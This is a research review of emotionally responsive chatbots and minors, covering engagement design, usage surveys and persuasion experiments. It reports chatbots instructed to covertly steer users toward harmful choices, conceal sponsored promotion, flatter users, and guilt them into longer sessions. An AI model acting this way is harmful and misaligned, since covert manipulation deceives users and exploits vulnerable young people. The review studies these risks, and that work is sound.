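# Emotionally responsive AI and minors: persuasion, engagement design and child safety

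## Emotionally responsive AI and its young users

Emotionally responsive AI is software that infers how a user feels from words, voice, face or body signals and adjusts its replies accordingly. Most of it takes the form of chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. Some are sold for companionship. Replika offers a personal "friend" or "partner", and Character.AI lets users talk to fictional characters and imitations of celebrities. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but plenty of people confide in it. A companion chatbot is any chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, even if its maker doesn't sell it for that purpose, so the term can include ChatGPT. Many users are minors (people under 18), including both children under 13 and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Their use raises the concerns that apparent care makes software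 more persuasive and that companies design the software to keep young people talking.

### From a mood to a reply

A 13-year-old might come home and type, "Today was awful. My group totally ignored all my ideas for our project." In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) used this message in an experiment with 11- to 15-year-olds and had a language model write two versions of the conversation that might follow.

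Emotionally responsive software has to detect distress before it can adapt to it. A voice product can measure pitch, pace and pauses, a camera can record facial expression, and a wristband can record heart rate. A separate program then turns these signals into a label such as "sad" with a probability attached. A text chatbot usually doesn't need a label, because its training text included many upset messages and the replies people gave to them. Words such as "awful" and "totally ignored" are enough to make a consoling reply more probable. Either method can misread a user, especially one who is being sarcastic or a distressed teenager who types "I'm fine".

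The model then samples its reply a word or word fragment at a time, based on its persona, stored notes and the conversation so far. The conversation conveys the user's mood, but the developer's training and instructions largely determine how the model responds. One version of Kim and colleagues' chatbot has a relational style, which signals warmth and commitment: "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other version, which they call transparent, points out that AI has no feelings and adds that "being ignored can be upsetting for students your age". Both encourage the student to raise the matter with the group. The relational chatbot's opening reply also ends with a question ("Want to talk about it?"), while none of the transparent chatbot's replies does. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the advocacy group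 Common Sense Media, lists follow-up questions and constant validation among the techniques that keep users in a conversation.

The persona is text that the developer, or sometimes the user, puts ahead of the conversation, giving the character a name, a history and a way of talking. The software feeds that text to the model at every turn, which keeps the character recognisable from one evening to the next. The model normally keeps nothing between conversations, but the product around it can provide memory by saving old messages or a short summary and inserting the relevant parts into later input. If the student comes back the next day, a saved note about the plan to speak up lets the chatbot open by asking how it went. To a 13-year-old this may look like a friend who has been wondering about it since last night, but the software only fetched the note when the app opened.

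### What older software did

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot much cruder than today's, matched keywords and turned users' statements back into questions, yet some users credited it with understanding. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define the ELIZA effect as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. It is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. The paper distinguishes anthropomorphism by users from anthropomorphic design, in which companies deliberately add human-like cues such as names, voices and emotional language.

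Users of scripted chatbots tended to lose the sense that they were talking to someone. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* describes Dr. Sbaitso, an early program that answered most things with "Why do you feel that way?" until its users gave up. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the sense of talking to an agent quickly disappears with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues are not persuaded that this persistence shows users are right. They point out that accuracy can decline over a long conversation, that even perfect consistency would not show that a model understands what it says, and that better performance might only strengthen the ELIZA effect.

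Notifications and recommendation feeds are more familiar ways of holding a young person's attention than companion chatbots. A notification is typically a prewritten line that the software sends at a moment likely to bring the user back. A feed such as TikTok's ranks videos that other people made, using signals like what the viewer watched, skipped or replayed. It can adapt to mood to a limited extent, if a sad teenager lingers on sad videos and gets more of them, but the teenager cannot tell it what happened at school and get an answer. A companion chatbot writes a new reply to what one person has just disclosed, and it can bring up the disclosure again later.

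### How human ratings shape a chatbot's manner

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word fragment well. At this stage it can continue almost any text but has no settled manner. They then train it on sample conversations and, after that, on human judgements, for which raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any reply. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score, so raters should prefer a reply that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Developers either adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring replies or have it write several candidates and send the one with the best score. Both methods give users more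 of what the raters liked. Raters tend to like warmth and being agreed with, so training meant to make chatbots helpful can also produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A company can also train a reward model on signs that users kept talking, rather than on anyone's opinion of quality, as the companion company Chai did.

### Persuasion, manipulation and engagement

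Persuasion is using communication to change what someone believes, wants or does. If a chatbot gives a student reasons for speaking to a group, and the student thinks them over and does it, the chatbot has persuaded the student, and most parents would not object. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement by exploiting a weakness or hiding its aim. A chatbot that answers "goodnight" by saying how lonely it will be plays on the student's guilt, and the student cannot see that a longer session may benefit the company. If a company designs its product to steer users this way, against their own intentions, the design is a dark pattern.

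Engagement is how long, how often and how intensively people use a product. An hour with a chatbot every evening is high engagement, regardless of the topic. Companies also track retention, the share of users still using a product a set number of days after first trying it. Neither is a good measure of influence, because a teenager can role-play a vampire story every evening for a month without changing any opinions, or ask one question about dieting, believe the answer and never open the app again.

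### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

The newest national figures for the United States, dated 27 October 2026, come from Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. It found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion. Among teenagers, 47% use one at least weekly, as do 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13, so the minimum age is not keeping many children out. Age assurance, which means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, ranges from identity documents to signals sent by an app store. Heavy use does not seem to mean enjoyment. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger ones enjoy AI "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment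 of any screen medium in the survey.

More teenagers use chatbots for information and schoolwork than for casual conversation. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. They found that 64% of teenagers use chatbots and about three in ten use them daily. Teenagers used them for information (57%), schoolwork (54%), fun (47%) and casual conversation (16%).

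Estimates of emotional use are much less settled. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers a separate sample of 1,204 people aged 9 to 17, interviewed in March 2026. The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students of the same ages, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), and published its own summary, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, Powell (2026) interviewed Hao Yu of Harvard Medical School about a survey of 1,727 people that included people over 18. Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) covers adolescents in England. The table adds an earlier survey of companion use, as summarized in *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* by CSBA, a school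 boards' association.

| Source | Who | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jed Foundation | US middle and high school students | Using AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half |
| Common Sense Media | US AI users aged 9–17 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| Powell | US, aged 12–21 | Using AI for mental health advice | Almost 20% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, aged 13–17 | Ever getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
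| CSBA | US, aged 13–17 | Using companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Sandle | Adolescents in England | Using chatbots for mental health support | Nearly 3% |

Some of this spread may be real growth, as Yu's team found a rise from one in eight to almost one in five in a year. But growth can hardly explain a range from 3% to more than half, and the wording of the questions probably explains much of the rest. A student who asks ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test will ruin their grade average is using AI while stressed, but might never call that mental health support. The figures also depend on who is counted. Common Sense Media's 37% covers only minors who use AI, and is equivalent to about 32% of its whole sample.

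Of the 37% of AI users in that survey who ever discuss feelings or problems with AI, nearly two-thirds do so a few times a month at most. Among all AI users surveyed, 5% do so daily and another 8% weekly. When asked whom they would go to first about feelings, 56% of all respondents chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot, though 14% of those who often feel lonely chose a chatbot. Emotional dependence is harder to find in these data. It means relying on a system for comfort in a way that is hard to give up and crowds out other support. While 42% of daily users said a month without AI would be hard, the question covered all uses of AI, including homework.

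The word "companion" is especially ambiguous. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025, is the source of the most quoted figure, that 72% of American teenagers have used one. The survey described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and its examples included chatting about one's day. The definition excluded homework helpers, but a teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably answer yes. A few months later, Pew found that only 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind. Companions are a type of chatbot, so their use should not exceed chatbot use overall. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain the discrepancy.

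The number is smaller when counted by purpose. In the same companion survey, 33% used companions for social interaction or relationships. Torney's testimony counts ChatGPT as a companion only when people use it for emotional or mental health support, which by Pew's figures would be closer to one teenager in eight. Adults' answers also vary with the wording. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 10% of adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. It seems safest to say that about two-thirds of American teenagers use software that could serve as a companion, and that somewhere between an eighth and a third have used it as one.

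### Why early adolescence may matter

Use rises fastest just before and around the start of adolescence. Kim and colleagues note that young adolescents are highly sensitive to peer judgment and to trouble with friends and family, and are still developing their understanding of other minds. Earlier work they cite found that those under 15 in particular can be quick to anthropomorphise chatbots, with some describing them as friends much like their human ones. A chatbot that is always available and never judgmental could therefore appeal more at 12 than at 30, but confirming this would take studies in which both age groups use the same chatbot.

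### How to read an experiment

Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily AI users feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use AI less than once a month or never. A survey like this cannot show whether lonely children seek out chatbots or chatbots make children lonelier. The psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data suggest both happen.

Researchers can tell these apart with a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets, say, the warm chatbot and who gets the plain one. With enough participants, the two groups will be much alike in loneliness, family life and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference too large for chance to explain can be attributed to the chatbot. Kim and colleagues used a variant in which every participant read both conversations in random order. The result of such an experiment holds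 for the kind of people who took part, over the time it lasted. Most controlled studies of emotionally responsive AI have enrolled adults, and an adult's opinion after ten minutes is weak evidence of how six months of use would affect a 13-year-old. Reports of serious harm to minors come mostly from lawsuits, where a plaintiff's account is an allegation that the company can contest.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect size. The commonest is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

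d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Kim and colleagues had adolescents rate their trust in each chatbot from 1 to 5. The relational chatbot averaged 3.95 and the transparent one 3.64, with a standard deviation of about 1.10. Dividing the difference in averages by the standard deviation gives an effect size, Cohen's d, of roughly 0.28. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 61% of those for the relational chatbot would be above the transparent one's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't reflect what is at stake. When each participant rates both versions, some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the individual differences instead, which gives a different number. A d of 0.28 can also come from a slight shift in everybody or a large shift in a few, and the distinction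 matters for a product with millions of young users.

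## Whether reading emotion makes a chatbot more persuasive

A chatbot that reads emotion may well persuade people, but its ability to read emotion may not be the reason. Testing this requires comparing two versions of the same chatbot that differ only in whether they receive information about the user's state. The closest experiment to this had 24 participants. Several much larger experiments test the question less directly, and they mostly point to other causes of persuasion. All the participants in these experiments were adults.

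### An argument with a chatbot that has your pulse

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) at Adelaide University gave 24 people aged 18 to 40 a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. Participants used a 1-to-7 scale to rate their agreement with 20 statements on subjects such as AI ethics and the cost of living, and picked four on which they had a clear position. They then held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes each, in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, argued the opposite side in at most two sentences at a time.

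In two of the conversations, the model also received data at every turn on how much the participant's heart rate and pupil width had varied since the chatbot's last message, with resting values for comparison. Its instructions were to infer the person's state from these body signals, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two conversations, it received neither the data nor these instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they could not tell from the equipment which kind of conversation they were having. They had one conversation of each kind before the experimenter told them that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils, and one of each kind afterwards.

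While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 2.33 out of 7 when it did not use their body signals and 3.75 when it did. This 1.42-point difference is large, about 0.8 on either version of Cohen's d, and was still 1.34 points after the researchers adjusted for the order of the conversations. However, 3.75 is still below the middle of the scale.

People can call an argument persuasive without changing their minds, so Wei and colleagues also compared agreement with each statement before and after the conversation. Across all four conversations, opinions shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the signals. Participants moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). Three conversations were excluded because the participant had started at the exact midpoint,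 which has no opposite side. Participants moved away from the chatbot's side in six conversations of each kind, so sensing seems to have shifted people who would otherwise have kept their opinions, without making anyone less likely to move away.

### What else changed along with the data

The main difficulty is that the chatbot got the data and the instructions together. In a preliminary test, four researchers judged replies that the model had written with both, with one or with neither. They saw adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the data. The combination clearly changed the replies, but telling a model to infer a state and pick a tone might make it argue differently whatever numbers it receives. The main experiment had no condition with meaningless numbers, so it's impossible to say whether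 the participant's actual pulse mattered or whether anybody's would have had the same effect.

The researchers also did not test whether the model inferred the right emotions. A pulse can rise with anger or interest, and in this experiment it may also have risen because a flashing red light showed participants that they had 50 seconds to reply. However, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) raises the possibility that rhetoric, such as appeals to emotion or authority, can persuade people even when the persuader has no accurate picture of what is in their minds.

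The chatbot also asked fewer questions when sensing was on, a change that has little to do with feelings. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% when sensing was off. Conversations were also slightly shorter with sensing on. A chatbot that makes statements may sound more convincing than one that keeps asking questions, in which case a developer could get the same gain by telling any chatbot to ask fewer questions. Torney's Senate testimony listed follow-up questions among the techniques for keeping users in a conversation, so a more persuasive style may not keep users talking longer.

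The sample of 24 people is also too small for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the extra attitude shift (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points, or from almost nothing to nearly double the estimate. Small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it. Each participant also argued about a different topic in each conversation, which adds noise that a sample this size can't average away.

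The results after disclosure are even harder to interpret, because disclosure always came at the halfway point. Persuasiveness ratings then dropped by about 1.6 points, and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points. The drop was sudden, which fits a reaction to the disclosure better than gradual boredom, but no group was told at another time or not told at all, so the researchers couldn't rule out an order effect. Participants' opinions still moved about as much in the second half as in the first. One participant who knew about the sensing said afterwards, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

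### Personal details against facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test of what makes chatbots persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average, then compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. In an average condition, the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

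The researchers tried personalisation in three ways. They put the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations accompanied by these details and others, such as age, gender and party. They also built a reward model that used the same information to choose among candidate replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point.

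The model was more persuasive when it concentrated on facts. The researchers randomly gave it one of eight persuasion strategies. When told only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved opinion by 8.3 points. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved opinion by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging, also did worse than the basic instruction. It was probably the closest this experiment came to testing emotional attentiveness. Differences in the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

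The chatbots could persuade people even when some of their claims were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling another model to make things up led to more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive.

A link between the number of claims and persuasion is only a correlation. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested it by removing possible causes of persuasion. In two experiments with 2,193 participants in total, American adults named a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 after an ordinary conversation, but by only 3.8 when the chatbot was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, even though it then told many more stories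 and appealed more often to the harm such beliefs do to other people. Presenting the conversation as a debate, which should remove any sense of a friendly chat, made no detectable difference.

A single message tailored to the person's belief had about four-fifths of the effect of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found a somewhat wider gap: conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message that was the same for everyone on an issue. Back-and-forth seems to help, but a single message has most of the persuasive effect, even though a chatbot can hardly respond to someone's changing mood in one message.

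None of this contradicts the Adelaide result outright. Hackenburg and colleagues personalised with fixed details, such as age and party, which can't show a model that its last remark annoyed someone. The wider evidence on personalisation is also mixed, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), citing an earlier study in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Still, the comparison is a reason for caution. A person's own written account of why they hold an opinion is surely more useful to an opponent than the variability of their pupils. If the written account adds less than a point in a hundred, it would be odd for pupil data to double the share of conversations in which people shift their opinion.

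### A chatbot that sounds emotional

Expressing emotion is different from reading it, and companion chatbots often do both. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 adults in the EU and the UK spend three minutes with a chatbot that was collecting for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

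Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = .07; chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 7% of the time). Participants found rational chatbots more competent than emotional ones. Pessimistic chatbots left people feeling worse and seemed less trustworthy and less competent, yet drew slightly larger donations, though this result was only borderline significant. The researchers suggest that people may give to relieve a low mood, but they did not test this.

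Participants who felt closer to the chatbot gave more, by about €1 for each point on a closeness scale, and those who felt more empathy for the cause gave more too. This doesn't show that closeness increased donations, because participants weren't randomly assigned to feel close to the chatbot. Someone who already cares about displaced animals might both warm to a chatbot that collects for them and give generously.

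The null result on donations has weaknesses. Participants weren't donating their own money, and the chatbots' personalities didn't always come across. In a separate check, only about a quarter of people recognised the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive. A stronger difference in manner might have had a stronger effect. The experiment does show that trust and behaviour don't always change together. The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study trusted the warmer chatbot a little more, but that alone doesn't show whether they would do what it suggested.

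### Hidden goals and named techniques

The most alarming figures come from chatbots with a secret aim. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 adults imaginary problems to solve with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Some chose a product to buy, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to cope with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend or criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, which for the emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the assistant for at least ten turns.

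One group had a neutral assistant meant to serve the user's interests. Another had an assistant instructed to steer the user covertly towards a particular harmful option, for which it would score 100 points. A third group's assistant had the same goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature, including guilt trips, charm and false urgency. On the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the plain manipulative assistant and 41.5% with the one that had the list, compared with 12.8% with the neutral assistant. The paper's abstract and results section give different figures for purchases, but in both, the figures for the manipulative assistants are more than 20 percentage points higher than for the neutral one.

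So the named strategies added little. Perhaps the model had already learned such techniques from its training text and used them once it was given a harmful goal. Emotion may still have mattered, because both manipulative assistants also had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions before each reply. (All three assistants, including the neutral one, had the user's scores on a personality test.) The trial therefore compares assistants that had both a harmful goal and emotional reasoning with one that had neither, so it can't show how much each contributed. An assistant with the hidden goal but no instruction to think about feelings would have helped to separate the two effects.

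Participants rarely noticed the manipulation, especially when the subject was emotional. On emotional subjects, 86% found the plain manipulative assistant helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral one, and fewer than 10% of those with either manipulative assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. However, participants were playing a role in a prewritten situation and had nothing to lose by taking bad advice. The researchers had also screened out people with mental health conditions, who might respond differently.

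Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested manipulative techniques in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. When they told Gemini 3 Pro to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt, it used them in 30.3% of its replies about public policy. When it had a covert goal but no such instructions, it used them in 8.8%. This difference had no significant effect on how many people changed their views on policy. Outside policy, the instructions did affect some outcomes. For example, they led more participants to reverse their preference between two health supplements. The finding that named techniques add little therefore does not always hold. Results from India also often differed from those in the other two countries.

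### Compared with a search engine

The best evidence comparing chatbots with earlier software comes from shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American adults who read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it retrieved as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

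| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Chatbots instructed to persuade were nearly three times as effective as search placement at getting people to choose sponsored books. Moving from a search box to a chat window made no significant difference by itself, so nearly all of the increase came from the instruction to persuade. Much of the chatbots' persuasion consisted of playing down the books that weren't sponsored, by attaching caveats to them or describing them in a few flat words. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the chatbots did more of this, and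 also where the chatbots tailored the pitch to them. The models picked their own tactics, so both findings are correlations.

A search engine can't do any of this. It can move a book up the page, but it can't explain to a particular reader why the others would disappoint. This gives chatbots a real advantage over older software, and it doesn't require reading emotion. Participants also didn't seem to regret their choices much. When offered a dollar instead of the book, those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept their choice about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points.

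### Whether it helps to be told

In the shopping experiment, the sponsored share was 61.2% without the warning and labels and 55.5% with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the margin of error includes both a drop of about 12 points and no drop at all. The labels had more effect on awareness. Salvi and colleagues scored how accurately participants could name the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias, and the average rose from 17.9% to 35.1% with the warning and labels. It fell to 9.5% when the chatbot was told to conceal its persuasion. The concealing chatbot was less persuasive than the open one but still far more persuasive than search, and some companies may accept less persuasion in exchange for being harder to detect.

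In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that a different kind of notice worked much better. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot about policy issues on which persuasion had worked well before. The chatbot used the fact-heavy instructions from the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Opinions moved by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. They moved by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

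The plain label probably failed because at least 98% of every group, including the one with no label, already knew they had been talking to an AI. This matters for regulation because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Such a notice may have other uses, but it doesn't appear to protect people from persuasion in a chat.

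Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may do little to weaken its effect. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the usual 10.9. Their experiment could have missed a modest reduction in the effect, but their figures make a cut by half unlikely. The shoppers also knew that the chatbot would promote certain books. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr added evidence of concealment, and learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose may give people more reason to doubt it than learning only that it is trying to persuade them. This is a guess, because they did not test the evidence of concealment separately. They also warn that such notices may lose their effect as people get used to them.

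The same reasoning might explain why participants' opinions in Adelaide still shifted after disclosure. The experimenter told them about a capability, that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupils. They did not see the instructions telling the chatbot to infer their state, adjust its tone accordingly and not mention doing so.

Another approach is to prepare users in advance. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested LLMimic, an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. The exercise significantly reduced how often a chatbot then persuaded them across three scenarios, including a request for a donation.

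### How far the claim holds for adults

It is well established that a chatbot with something to promote can change what adults think and choose, and the shopping experiment shows that it can do so far more effectively than search placement. There is much weaker evidence that this happens because the chatbot adapts to emotion. The direct support comes from one experiment with 24 people, in which the chatbot's instructions and style of arguing changed along with the data. The larger studies suggest that facts and a persuasive goal account for most of the persuasion, so if reading emotion adds anything on questions of policy, the true effect is probably much smaller than the one found in Adelaide.

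However, most of the evidence concerns subjects on which there are facts to cite. Someone deciding whether to forgive a friend can't be persuaded with statistics, so a chatbot's sensitivity to mood might matter more in such decisions. The trial by Sabour and colleagues is the only one here that covers decisions of this kind, and its participants were harder to sway on emotional problems than on purchases (32% against 49% switched to a harmful option, across all three assistants). But the problems they took to the assistant weren't their own, and they had never used it before, whereas a companion chatbot may have months of a user's confidences to draw on.

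A better test of the Adelaide result would give every participant a chatbot with the same instructions and a similar supply of facts and questions, but for half of them the chatbot would receive someone else's heart rate and pupil data.

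## How minors respond to warm chatbots and confident robots

All of these persuasion experiments enrolled adults, and persuasion is the outcome with the least evidence in minors. Researchers who work with minors have mostly measured other outcomes, such as whether a young person likes a chatbot, trusts it or gives the same answer as a robot. A 12-year-old can like a chatbot and still ignore its advice, or can conform to a robot (change an answer to match the robot's) without believing the new answer.

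### Two replies to the same student

In a preregistered study, Kim and colleagues recruited 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Parent and child each read both transcripts about the student whose ideas the group ignored. Near the end, the student decides to say something the next day. The relational chatbot calls this brave, says it is proud and promises support whatever happens. The transparent chatbot calls the decision thoughtful and says that speaking clearly tends to help groups work together. The two give much the same advice, but the relational chatbot talks as though it had a personal stake in the outcome.

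Of the adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% thought both equally good. These percentages leave out 27 adolescents who didn't want to chat with either, almost as many as the 35 or so who preferred the transparent one. If they are included, the share who preferred the relational chatbot falls to about 60%. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, but 53.4% still preferred the relational chatbot, while 28.8% preferred the transparent one and 17.8% thought both equally good.

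The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5, with these average results:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Liking | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but it would be safer to say that they found the transparent chatbot helpful and the relational one somewhat more so. This matters for design, because similar helpfulness would mean that a company could make a chatbot less human-like without making it seem less useful. The gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which the researchers do count as a difference. In their statistical model, which adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender, the difference in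 trust was significant (p = .015) and the difference in helpfulness was not (p = .082). But a non-significant result doesn't show that two things are equal. With 284 participants and standard deviations of 1.04 and 1.14, the helpfulness gap of 0.41 would be significant in an ordinary paired test, so the adjustment must be the reason it wasn't significant in the model.

The transcripts also differ in more than the chatbot's style. In the relational version, the student's day was "awful" and the group "totally ignored" the ideas, while in the transparent version the day "wasn't good" and the group "didn't pay attention". The student thanks only the relational chatbot. Some of the extra closeness might therefore come from reading about a student who is more upset and seems grateful. Participants also only read these conversations, so their ratings are first impressions of a chatbot talking to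 someone else.

### Who preferred the relational chatbot

Adolescents who preferred the relational style had weaker family relationships, according to their parents. They averaged 46.6 on a scale where 50 is typical and the standard deviation is 10, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent style and 50.7 for those who liked both equally. The relational group also had worse peer relationships than the group that liked both, but not reliably worse than the transparent group. They reported more stress and anxiety than the transparent group (51.3 against 44.9 for anxiety), but not reliably more than the group that liked both. Parents' ratings of depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups.

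Because the order was random, the transcripts can explain the difference in ratings, but the link with family relationships is only a correlation. Like the link between loneliness and AI use, it could run in either direction, since 58% of the sample had already used a companion app. Something else, such as parenting style, might instead affect both. The link remained when the researchers adjusted separately for chatbot use and mental health diagnoses, which makes those explanations less likely but doesn't establish a direction.

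Age made little difference among participants aged 11 to 15. The younger ones trusted the relational chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.15 between age and trust), but they did not see it as more human than the older ones did.

### A robot that argued about circuits

González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) came closer than Kim and colleagues to measuring influence. In *Sense and Sensibility*, they checked whether Swedish high-school students changed their answers after hearing a robot's arguments. The 40 students had an average age of 17.7, so some were probably already 18. Each sat alone with a Furhat, a tabletop robot head with a projected face, and judged eight statements about electric circuits as true or false. For each statement, the student chose an answer, the robot agreed or disagreed and gave four arguments, and the student gave a final answer. The robot followed a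 script and did not use a language model. It argued for the correct answer on six statements and for the wrong one on two.

To find out what the students would have managed without the robot, the researchers used a test of 19 questions that teachers had given about a month earlier. They analysed it with item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The probability of a correct answer is

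p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. If c is 0.25, a student whose ability exactly matches the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of being right. The researchers then simulated the answers 10,000 times to see how far luck alone could move a student from the expected result. (Four students had missed the test, so their estimates came from their first answers in the experiment.)

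The estimates are rough, partly because the test had three options per question and the experiment had two. Still, before the robot gave its arguments, 35 of the 40 students performed about as well as their ability predicted. Afterwards, 75% departed from that prediction, doing better when the robot was right and worse when it was wrong.

The robot was wrong on the two easiest questions. Students had already picked the wrong answer in 35 of 80 cases, and none of them changed it. In the other 45 cases they began with the right answer but gave it up in 34 (76%), raising the number of wrong answers from 35 to 69. When the robot was right, students who disagreed with it changed their answers in 83 of 94 cases (88%). Students may have been a little better at resisting bad arguments than good ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

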